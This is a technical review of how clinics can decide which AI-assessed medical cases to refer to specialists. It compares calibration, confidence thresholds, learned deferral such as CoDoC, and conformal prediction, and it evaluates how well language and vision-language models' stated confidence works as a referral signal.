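A clinic could choose which cases to refer to a specialist in at least three ways. It could refer patients whose probability of disease falls within a set range, refer cases in which the model's confidence in its answer is below some level, or rank all cases by uncertainty and refer the most uncertain first until the specialists have no time left. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the ranking method to test models on eye photographs, referring a fixed proportion of the images to an expert, starting with the most uncertain.

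A hypothetical clinic shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its 1,000 patients have perfectly calibrated probabilities: 700 are at 0.5%, 200 at 5%, 60 at 15%, 30 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The costs are those above, a review costs 1, and the specialist has a 10% error rate. Under the confidence and uncertainty rules, the clinic accepts the model's more likely answer for every patient it doesn't refer.

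| Rule | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defer if disease probability is 1.7% to 24% | 260 | 1,001 |
| Defer if answer confidence is below 80% | 30 | 2,443 |
| Defer if answer confidence is below 96% | 300 | 1,209 |
| Defer the 200 most uncertain cases | 200 | 1,511 |
| Defer the 200 cases in which a review saves most | 200 | 1,080 |

The 80% confidence rule defers only the 30 patients with a 50% chance of disease, and the clinic should act on them without a specialist review. It clears everyone with a 5% or 15% chance, because the model is 95% or 85% confident that they are healthy. If the clinic instead acted on every patient above 4.8% whom the rule did not defer, the cost would fall to 1,748, which is still far too high because the specialist would be reviewing the wrong patients.

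A model is equally confident in its answer whether it puts the probability of disease at 5% or 95%. When one type of error is more harmful than the other, the patients who need a review are not spread symmetrically around 50%. Raising the confidence cut-off to 96% refers the patients at 5%, but it also refers the 10 at 90%, one of whom the specialist is likely to send home ill. Any cut-off that includes a patient at 5% must also include one at 90%, because the model is less confident in its answer for the second patient. The rule works only in Chow's setting, where the two errors are equally harmful and the specialist is equally good with sick and healthy patients.

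Ranking by uncertainty has the same defect, since it puts the patients at 50% first. A clinic with 200 reviews should use them all for the patients at 5%, where a review saves 2.78, compared with 1.33 at 15%. To find these patients, it can raise the review cost in its calculation above the true cost until the number of cases in the band matches the number of appointments. A busy clinic then refers patients in a narrow band around 4.8%, and a quiet one refers patients in a wider band.

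The rules also differ in how much calibration they need. The probability band requires only that the model put each patient on the correct side of 1.7% and 24%. The confidence rule requires both calibration and equal costs. Ranking requires only the right order, so it looks like the safe choice for a badly calibrated model.

A rule that refers the most uncertain cases first depends on their order, which some calibration errors change. Suppose one patient scores 30% and another 80%. The first score is closer to 50%, so that case goes to the specialist first. If the model has overestimated everyone's odds by a factor of two, the true risks are about 18% and 67%, and the second patient should have gone first. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the order stays correct if the model's only error is being too extreme in both directions, which temperature scaling can fix.

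A clinic that distrusts the model's probabilities can set its two cut-offs directly on the scores, using patients with known outcomes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a version that needs neither true probabilities nor costs. The method searches for two points on the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, while keeping two reject rates within set limits. The clinic still has to choose those limits, and its choice implies a view about costs.

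### Uncertainty-based referral for diabetic retinopathy

Much of the research on deferring uncertain cases uses retinal photographs from people with diabetes. High blood sugar damages the retina's small blood vessels, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and screening programmes look for it before it affects sight.

An early study, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ranked a public set of test images by a neural network's uncertainty and removed the most uncertain ones. With 20% removed, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when 20% were removed at random, so the uncertainty estimates picked out harder images. However, the test used a cut-off of 50% and measured accuracy only on the images that remained.

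That second limitation affects most of this work. A model's coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A model can lower its selective risk by deferring more cases, and this rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) warns against reading results for accepted cases as results for the whole population.

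Calibration affects how well such referral works. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, varied the network's architecture, the method of estimating uncertainty and the amount of training data, and found a strong relationship between good calibration and effective referral. More training data might improve both, so this relationship alone doesn't show that calibration improves referral. But they also recalibrated networks after training, which helped referral find the images that were hard to classify. Recalibration adds no training images, so this result is better evidence that calibration itself matters.

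The result only partly fits the arithmetic above. For a yes-or-no diagnosis from a single network, temperature scaling can't improve a ranking, but a correction that shifts all the scores in one direction can. Recalibrating several networks before averaging them can also improve it.

The screening system NaIA-RD takes the other approach and refers on disease probability. According to *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its developers recalibrated the retinopathy score, which cut the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.006, and set the referral threshold at 10%. They worried that clinicians would find it counterintuitive to see a referral for a patient with a 10% probability, so the system displays a transformed score with a different referral threshold. This may well prevent confusion, but clinicians no longer see the calibrated probability.

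NaIA-RD also has a separate classifier that checks whether a photograph is good enough to grade. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* recommends using such a check alongside any uncertainty rule, because a model forced to classify an unreadable image can return an answer that looks definite. For example, none of the rules in the table above would refer a blurred photograph that scored 0.5%.

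### Learning where the clinician is right

The three-action calculation used the same two error rates for the specialist in every case, but a radiologist may be excellent at finding fractures and only average at judging heart size. Learned deferral estimates, for each case, whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right.

In the standard version, the best rule is to defer to the clinician when the clinician is more likely to be right than the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model is 85% confident, the case should go to a clinician who gets 95% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 80% right. One common method trains a network with an output for each diagnosis and an extra output for "defer". Training rewards a high "defer" score on cases that the clinician diagnosed correctly.

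This improves on Chow's flat fee, but the standard rule still counts all errors equally. For a patient with a 10% probability of disease, the model's answer of "no disease" is right 90% of the time, as is the specialist from the example, so the rule favors neither. Yet with the example's costs, the expected cost is 10 for clearing this patient, 4.5 for acting and about 2.5 for asking the specialist. A learned rule for medicine therefore needs separate figures for how often the clinician misses disease and how often the clinician raises a false alarm.

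### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) keeps the two figures separate. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, designed it for hospitals that buy diagnostic software and can't alter it. They described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023.

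*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that needs the diagnostic software's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis (for example, from a biopsy) for each past case. It doesn't use the image itself. From these cases, CoDoC estimates how accurate the software and the clinicians are at each score. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity, and CoDoC calculates the advantage of deferring to a clinician at each score. It defers where the advantage is positive, usually in a band of intermediate scores.

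A simpler method is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the best, but with few past cases, many pairs do equally well. CoDoC instead smooths its estimates so that the advantage changes sign at definite points. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large training sets, but CoDoC did better with a small one.

CoDoC learns from local cases what each of the software's scores means, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. But it depends on that meaning staying the same, so a new scanner could make its decisions unreliable, just as it does with a fixed threshold.

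Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the past mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer within 39 months. The usual process, with two readers and a third opinion if needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. The software alone had 64.9% and 93.9%. When CoDoC chose between the software and the usual process, it reached 68.3% and 96.9% at one setting, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives fell by 25%, although these specificities imply about 20%.

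At another setting, sensitivity rose to 71.0% but specificity fell to 95.1%. For every 1,000 women screened, that means about 0.5 more cancers found and about 10 more false alarms, or about 18 false alarms for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues treated the lower specificity as "non-inferior" because it was within a margin of five percentage points. That margin is very generous for screening, since a five-point fall would more than double the false alarms. Whether the setting is an improvement depends on the costs, and at the example's ratio of 100 to 5 it is barely worthwhile.

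The tuberculosis results are more informative about when deferral can help. In Dhaka, radiologists and five commercial programs read the chest X-rays of 23,954 people to decide who needed a sputum test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it required a human reading for roughly one in every three or four people. It didn't improve on the two best programs.

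To give CoDoC its best chance, the researchers then let it use up to ten separate bands of scores and trained it on the test data, which is normally not allowed. Even so, it hardly improved on those two programs. The radiologists did not do enough better in any range of scores to make deferral worthwhile, so no rule based on the score alone could have succeeded. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it buys a deferral system.

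CoDoC also worked at an American screening centre that had supplied no training images to the software, which did worse there than in Britain. After CoDoC was retrained on local cases, specificity was 3.2 percentage points higher than a single radiologist's at similar sensitivity, with 55% fewer human readings. The researchers reported an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. In a different American dataset, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% with no change in sensitivity, but the test set had only about 30 cancers.

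All of this research used old records. The radiologists had read the images as part of their normal work, not as a separate set of cases that were difficult for a machine. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical.

### Deferral since CoDoC

Later studies have mostly tested learned deferral with real clinicians, with mixed results. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The software alone was correct on 92.0% of the findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. A standard deferral system, which chose between the software and an unaided radiologist, was correct on only 92.0%.

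When Sun and colleagues added the option of deferring to a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. But a version that used only the type of finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did just as well, and that version amounts to a fixed list assigning each type of finding to a reader. The case-by-case scores added nothing in this dataset, which was small and required the researchers to pool the radiologists' answers into one.

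Passing more cases to doctors can increase total errors. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, studied ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with readings by 66 doctors. They measured the combined errors of the model and the doctors at each level of coverage, rather than selective risk. Passing uncertain cases to doctors reduced total errors until the doctors were taking over cases that the model handled better.

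For images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the best combination of doctors and model raised the F1 score (an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value) about four points above either alone, with 75% less of the doctors' time. Konuk and colleagues also found that the model needed to defer more often in new hospitals to get the best results, so a confidence cut-off chosen in one place may not suit another. The usual calibration measures didn't identify the most useful model. Temperature scaling had a mediocre calibration error but helped doctors most on familiar kinds of images.

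Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In the worked example, if a tired specialist missed 20% of disease cases instead of 10%, the band for review would shrink from 1.7–24% to about 1.9–14%.

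Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the time and the clinician's recent record to decide when to defer. On chest X-rays, it raised the average AUC from 0.792 to about 0.837 compared with ordinary learned deferral. The size of the gain means little, because the radiologist was simulated and the researchers exaggerated the decline in performance over the working week to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also point out that the system gets feedback on the clinician's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired clinician, it can't detect when that clinician has recovered.

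### What the deferral rule has to know

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains what calibration a deferral system needs. Besides a well-calibrated model, the system needs a rejector, the part that decides who handles each case, that can estimate the clinician's chance of being right. Those estimates must be calibrated within groups fine enough to separate the cases where the clinician is better than the model from the rest.

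Suppose a model is 85% confident in two equally common kinds of case, and the clinician is right 95% of the time on the first kind and 70% on the second. A rejector that doesn't distinguish them estimates the clinician's accuracy at 82.5%. This estimate is perfectly calibrated on average, but the system never defers because 82.5% is below the model's 85%. A rejector that distinguished the two kinds would defer the first to the clinician, and accuracy would rise from 85% to 90%.

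Deciding which cases to refer gets harder as the clinician gets better, because an expert's strengths may lie in many small groups of cases, and the rejector (the part of the system that makes this decision) has to identify them all. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that a rejector able to do this might model the expert's judgement so well that the expert would no longer be needed.

The demand can also be impossible to meet. A GP may know that a patient's mother died of melanoma, or that the mole wasn't there in the spring. If the software has only the photograph, it can't identify this as a case in which the GP would do better. At best, it can use the GP's average accuracy for photographs like this one. This is an objection to using software alone to assign cases, because clinicians are most valuable when they have information that the software lacks. The problem is much smaller when the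 specialist also sees only the image, as in most remote reading.

### When the model and the physician disagree

If a physician examines the patient anyway, the clinic can compare the physician's opinion with the model's and seek a third only when they differ. Information that the physician has and the model lacks can then affect the decision. Konuk and colleagues tested a similar rule, in which an expert decided whenever the model abstained or disagreed with a less experienced doctor. Performance was steadier than when the model read first, but a doctor had to read every patient's case.

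How much work a rule triggered by disagreement creates depends on the error rates. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the model and the physician each miss 10% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 180 patients, of whom about 11 have cancer. Both are wrong about roughly 10 patients, of whom fewer than one, on average, has cancer. In reality, the two tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so they will both miss more cancers than this, and the rule can't catch those.

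A rule based only on whether the physician and the model disagree also ignores the model's probability. A flag from this physician works like a positive test result and multiplies the odds of disease by nine. If the model's estimate was 2%, the risk is now about 16%, and a specialist's opinion is well worth having. If the estimate was 0.1%, the risk is still below 1%, and under the example's costs the patient should go home. This calculation works only if the model is well calibrated at very low risks, where there are few cases to check it against.

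This way of combining opinions also assumes that the person and the model make independent errors. Nalisnick and colleagues tested it on photographs of everyday objects that both people and models had labelled. The better a model's calibration, the more its predictions overlapped with the people's judgements, so the calculation counted the same evidence twice. The most accurate combination used a badly calibrated model. For skin lesions, they simulated a clinician who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the model had only the image. Here, better calibration improved the combined predictions. A GP's knowledge of the patient is therefore likely to add more than a second look at the same photograph.

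Some researchers predict disagreement between doctors instead of waiting for it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a model to estimate from patient data, such as an image, how much doctors would disagree about the diagnosis. Their model was better at identifying cases that needed a second opinion than the usual method, which trains a model to diagnose and then calculates an uncertainty score from its probabilities. One likely reason is that the usual method learns about disagreement only indirectly.

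*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a chest X-ray program already in use. Radiologists disagreed with the program 6.5% of the time on average. The researchers estimated that predicting these disagreements, and using the predictions to change how the program presented its findings, would reduce the radiologists' burden by a modest 4.8%, even if 5% of the disagreements on urgent findings got a second reading.

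*Doubting AI Predictions* (2022) proposes choosing as second reader the expert most likely to disagree with the software, because someone who would agree anyway adds little. The clinic may then hear too many objections to correct answers. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) concludes that second opinions help people rely on software appropriately only if they don't contradict it too often when it is right, and suggests asking for them only when the model's confidence is low. Like the confidence rule, this would miss errors made with high confidence, which in medicine can be the most harmful.

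### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has the model return a set of diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A natural deferral rule is to accept the diagnosis if the set contains only one and refer the case to a specialist otherwise.

*AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management* describes the usual steps, for a program that recognises 40 kinds of food:

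1. Take labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on, in this study 400 images.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high number means that the model did badly.
3. Put the numbers in order and find the one that about 90% of them don't exceed. With 400 images, it is the 361st smallest.
4. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 minus that number.

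On average, at least 90% of new sets will then contain the correct label, even if the model is poor. A poor model produces larger sets. Requiring 95% or 99% also makes the sets larger, so more cases would go to a specialist.

The guarantee requires the new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. A new camera, a different population or a change in prevalence breaks this condition. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* notes that image classifiers have lost a lot of accuracy when researchers moved them from one retinopathy dataset to another. A hospital facing such a change needs new labelled cases, just as it would for recalibration.

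Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over all patients. If 6% of patients have cancer, a program that always returned the set "no cancer" would satisfy it. Carrying out the steps separately for patients with cancer would guarantee an average sensitivity of 90%, but only with enough confirmed cancers to set the limit.

The guarantee that 90% of sets contain the right answer does not apply to the cases that the clinic accepts. Suppose that for a yes-or-no diagnosis, 40% of the sets contain both answers and go to a specialist. Those sets always contain the right answer, so if 10% of all sets are wrong, the errors are all among the other 60%, and about 17% of accepted cases are wrong. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* advises checking how often the sets are right, how they perform in subgroups and whether the thresholds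 are stable before using such methods to decide when a model should abstain. The guarantee also doesn't weigh one kind of error against another, so a clinic that wants a missed cancer to count 20 times as much as a false alarm has to build that into the rule separately.

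## Language models' stated confidence as a referral signal

Every rule for referring a case to a specialist starts from a score. A conventional diagnostic model is designed to produce one, but a large language model produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also produces text, from input that includes an image. A clinic that wants to use either for referral must first get a score from it, and some methods of doing this work much better than others.

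### Ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, for example as a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. This needs no access to the model's internal workings, and the clinician can see the number on the screen. One prompt in *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) requests two ratings from 0 to 10, one for what the model saw in the image and one for its reasoning. A prompt can also request the probability that the patient has the disease, which is the number to compare with a referral threshold.

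Some models don't give a usable confidence. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model to answer medical questions, then asked it for probabilities as well as answers. None of its 726 responses contained a probability. Before the training, the model had stated a confidence in 8 of 20 responses, and it was always zero.

Another way to measure a language model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software with access to the model can look these up. Suppose that after the question "Is there a tumour?" the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% and "no" 50%, with the rest spread over other words. If only those two answers are counted, the probability of "yes" is 30/80, or 37.5%. For longer answers, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each option, then rescales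 the results to add up to 100%. These are the probabilities that the model will produce particular words, and they may not match how often the diagnosis is right.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed evidence on stated confidence. One study found that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. Another found that stated confidence follows how strongly the model is committed to its answer, while token probabilities follow whether the answer is correct.

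A clinic can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count the answers. If eight out of ten are "tumour", the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Finally, developers can train a separate model to estimate confidence. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, had a language model check 100 spinal MRI reports for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine, a total of 1,800 yes-or-no questions. They asked the model to state the probability of each condition. They also recorded the numbers in its final layer as it wrote, and trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into a probability.

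On 540 test questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 for the stated probabilities and 0.01 for the trained scorer. About 95% of the answers were "no", so the ECE mostly reflects patients without the condition. With more weight on the less common predictions, the errors were 0.23 for the stated probabilities and 0.08 for the scorer. The stated probabilities still ranked the cases fairly well. Averaged over all rates of deferral, accuracy on the cases not deferred was 98.8% with the stated probabilities and 99.7% with the scorer. The language model was from the Llama 2 generation, which is several years old, and the scorer needed labelled cases from the same collection of reports.

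A broader comparison reached a similar result. According to Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, an earlier version of *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared nine ways of estimating confidence in five vision-language models on three sets of medical questions. Trained scorers and token probabilities often allowed safer automation than stated confidence, but the results varied widely by model and question type. The methods differed most on high-confidence answers, which a clinic would want to accept without review.

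### Eight models and 3,888 brain scans

In November 2026, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested whether models' stated confidence could be used to decide which brain scans a clinician needs to see. They used 1,206 MRI slices from 150 people previously treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, classified each slice separately by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

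The correct labels for the patients' slices came from earlier researchers' outlines of tumour and treatment damage. A slice counted as abnormal if the outlined area was at least 25 square millimetres, and 70% of the patients' slices met that threshold. All the volunteers' slices counted as normal.

For each model, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold. They recorded the largest share of slices the model could keep, deferring the rest, with no more than 5%, 10% or 20% of its kept answers wrong. The table shows how well each model did on the task and the share of patients' slices it could keep at the 20% limit.

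| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, patients | Specificity, volunteers | Average stated confidence | Slices kept at 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 62% | 96% | 88–90% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 87% | 71% | 67–73% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 98% | 84% | 67–70% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 47% | 27% | 87–89% | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 81% | 73% | 95% | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 53% | 92–94% | 48.3% |
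| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 63% | 80–81% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 69% | 95–96% | 57.8% |

On the patients' slices, no threshold kept errors at or below 5% for any model. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and every other model could keep at most 2.5%. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the right answers, so thresholds chosen in advance would probably do worse. If a model could keep no slices even with this advantage, that is strong evidence that its confidence didn't work as a referral signal.

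The models did poorly at the task, and their stated confidence barely reflected this. MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data, stated 95% confidence on average but missed more than half of the abnormal slices. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest abnormalities nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was only slightly higher for the largest (96%) than for the smallest (95%). The models also used few distinct confidence values. Most gave the same value, such as 90, to hundreds of slices, so a threshold can't separate them.

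Recalibration would not help, because temperature scaling and similar methods leave the slices in the same order.

### Why the confidence reversed

Gemma-4-12B shows most clearly what went wrong. Its average confidence was 97% when it answered "tumour", whether the answer was right or wrong, and just over 90% when it answered "no tumour", again whether right or wrong. The table compares these figures with how often each answer was correct. (The 44% follows from the model's sensitivity and specificity.)

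| Answer | Average confidence | Correct among patients | Correct among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tumour" | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| "No tumour" | 90.5% | 44% | 100% |

Most slices from the patients were abnormal, so "tumour" was usually right, and higher confidence went with correct answers. None of the volunteers had a tumour, so "tumour" was always wrong, and higher confidence went with errors, even though the model behaved in much the same way in both groups. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the groups for all eight models, although it was close to zero for two of them.

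Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two possible sources of such a correlation with a formula. The covariance, which is positive when higher confidence goes with correct answers, is:

covariance = *q* × (1 − *q*) × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) × (PPV − NPV) + link within each answer

Here *q* is the share of "tumour" answers, *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the average confidence in "tumour" and "no tumour", and PPV and NPV are the shares of those answers that are correct. The first part depends on which answer the model gives more confidently and how common tumours are in the group. The second part measures whether, among answers of the same kind, the correct ones get higher confidence. A useful deferral rule needs the second part unless the clinic is willing to accept every answer of one kind.

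For Gemma-4-12B, the first part is about +0.006 among the patients and −0.016 among the volunteers. The second part is always zero among healthy people, since every "tumour" answer is wrong and every "no tumour" answer is right. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had the averages they needed for only four models, and some of these averages combined both groups. In one of the four, InternVL2.5-8B, a small link within each answer partly offset the pattern.

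A clinic might as well ignore a model's stated confidence if it mostly repeats the model's answer. With errors limited to 20%, accepting every "tumour" answer from Gemma-4-12B would keep 51.9% of the patients' slices, compared with 48.3% using the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, the figures were 35.2% and zero. Confidence was useful for Qwen3.6-27B, whose "tumour" answers as a group had an error rate just above the 20% limit.

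Even these figures overstate the benefit for referral. A patient with a "tumour" answer would see a specialist anyway, so a rule that accepts "tumour" answers and defers the rest saves no specialist's time. Only accepting "no tumour" answers can save time, and among the patients those answers were wrong at least 54% of the time for every model. They would be more reliable where tumours are rarer. If 10% of slices were abnormal and Gemma-4-12B had the same sensitivity and specificity, about 6% of its "no tumour" answers would be wrong, still twice NICE's 3% referral threshold. But the share of its "tumour" answers that were wrong would rise from 17% to 81%.

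The study compares patients with healthy volunteers, which few others do, and it shows how misleading a test on only one group can be. On the volunteers alone, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit without deferring any slices because it seldom answered "tumour", but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices in the patients. However, the skull had been removed from the patients' images and not from the volunteers', so the models could have told the groups apart by that alone.

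The labels are also imperfect. No radiologist read each slice, and an abnormality outlined with the help of several kinds of scan may be invisible on the one the model saw. To check whether this explained the failure, the researchers tested four models on large abnormalities and on normal slices far from any outlined area. Still no threshold met the 5% limit, though Gemma-4-12B could now keep 31% of slices under the 10% limit. A missed tumour and a false alarm count equally towards all the limits.

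### Skin photographs

Dolphin and Knowles found a similar problem with commercial models in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (September 2026). They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash photographs people had taken of their own skin. Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from one to five. Three dermatologists had already done the same for every case.

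Across 318 cases, diagnoses that the models rated with higher confidence were more likely to be on at least one dermatologist's list. The ratings were too high, since diagnoses rated five out of five matched a list only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini, but recalibration could correct that.

However, the first diagnosis on the list got nearly the same rating in every case, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 for all three models with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. The average over all the diagnoses was 3.0 to 3.2, so those further down the list must have had lower ratings. Much of the apparent link between confidence and correctness probably comes from this drop, because a model's first diagnosis is more likely to be right than its third. The ratings help a doctor compare the diagnoses on one list, but they don't show which patients need a doctor.

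Dolphin and Knowles measured how hard each case was by the dermatologists' confidence in their own first diagnoses. Its correlation with the model's confidence was very low, at 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. These correlations don't quite test whether a model's confidence predicts its own errors, because a model may find different cases difficult from the ones dermatologists do. However, the models' confidence ratings varied too little to predict their errors well.

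In a subset of 78 difficult cases, Gemini's first diagnosis when given only the photographs matched the top choice of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist. A model can do about as well as a specialist by this measure even when its stated confidence is no useful warning of its mistakes.

The study gave all errors equal weight. Confidence in a diagnosis is also an imperfect basis for referral, because a model that can't distinguish between two harmless rashes has low confidence even though the patient may not need a specialist. All the photographs came from one American collection, so the study can't show whether the ratings would mean the same elsewhere.

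### Models that score the options

Some developers avoid stated confidence by building models that write no text. They follow the example of Jev, a kind of model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. The user supplies a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. If the answers are diagnoses, a clinic can compare each one's probability with a referral threshold.

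Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. They removed some of the upper layers and the parts that produce text, and added a component that scores each answer option. They trained it on about 174,000 medical questions with images and tested it on another 36,286. Its accuracy was 62.33% on all the test questions and 92.67% on the 14.4% it was most confident about. Its ECE was about 0.06.

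This is a much more useful signal than the brain MRI models gave, but a hospital could not rely on those percentages. About 92% of the test consists of four-option questions about figures from scientific papers, such as which bones an image shows. Even at the best setting, the model would refer more than 85% of the questions and get about one in 14 of the rest wrong. Its answers also depend partly on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, 9.4% of its correct answers to the figure questions became wrong.

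The skin images in the test are closer to a referral decision. MedJev correctly labelled 146 of 171 melanomas, but it labelled about a quarter of the 909 ordinary moles as melanoma, so at most about 39% of its melanoma labels were right. The developers had given each diagnosis in the skin data the same total weight in training, so one melanoma counted for more than one ordinary mole. This weighting treats some misses as worse than false alarms, but it depends on how rare a disease is instead of how much harm a miss does. It may also have inflated the predicted risks, as with the knee MRI model.

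Tang and Chen give better evidence about whether scoring the options improves confidence. They trained two models from the same starting point on the same 23,558 images and tested them on 726 others. One wrote its answers as text, and they calculated its confidence from token probabilities. The other, OmniMed-Jev, scored the options. The text-writing model answered about as well as OmniMed-Jev on most tasks and was better at counting blood cells. The table gives results for the three other kinds of task, with the text-writing model first. "Accuracy" is how often the most probable option was correct, and the last column is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage.

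| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a diagnosis or tissue type | 55% / 64% | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 52% / 94% | 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Heart and eye measurements | 47% / 48% | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.23 / 0.23 |

OmniMed-Jev was better calibrated on every task, but its large advantage on chest X-rays is less impressive than it looks. To get token probabilities, Tang and Chen had to ask the text-writing model a separate yes-or-no question about each finding. It had not learned to answer such questions and was right only 52% of the time. Token probabilities were also a problem in the first task, where the model's written answers were correct in 127 of 200 cases but the option with the highest token probability was correct in only 110.

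In that first task, the text-writing model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as OmniMed-Jev's. Most of the improvement was in how closely confidence matched the share of answers that were correct, and ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of this without a new kind of model. OmniMed-Jev was also trained in more detail, with a separate target for every finding on an X-ray, so its advantage may not come entirely from scoring the options.

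Tang and Chen also tried adding "none" as an option. Its probability averaged 40% when the model's decision was correct and 17% when it was wrong, whereas a working warning would have had a higher probability on wrong decisions. They could not explain why.

Both systems had their calibration tested only on data from the same sources as their training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues provide some evidence about other data, since they ran OmniMed-Jev on their own test questions. It was right 95% of the time on children's chest X-rays from a collection it had trained on, but only 33% of the time on questions about scientific figures, where guessing would give about 25%. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether its confidence fell too. If its confidence had stayed high, a confidence threshold would have accepted many wrong answers. OmniMed-Jev's results also give a missed disease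 no more weight than any other error.

### Lung nodules

Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, kept stated confidence and recalibrated it. Their system judges whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is malignant. The language model receives a sentence about the nodule rather than the scan. The sentence gives the nodule's size and position and describes features such as its shape and edges, based on radiologists' ratings. The researchers convert the model's stated confidence into a probability of malignancy with Platt scaling, fitted on patients outside the test set. If the probability is below 22% or above 78%, the system accepts the language model's answer. Otherwise the case goes to a "specialist", a neural network called Certain-Net that analyses the scan.

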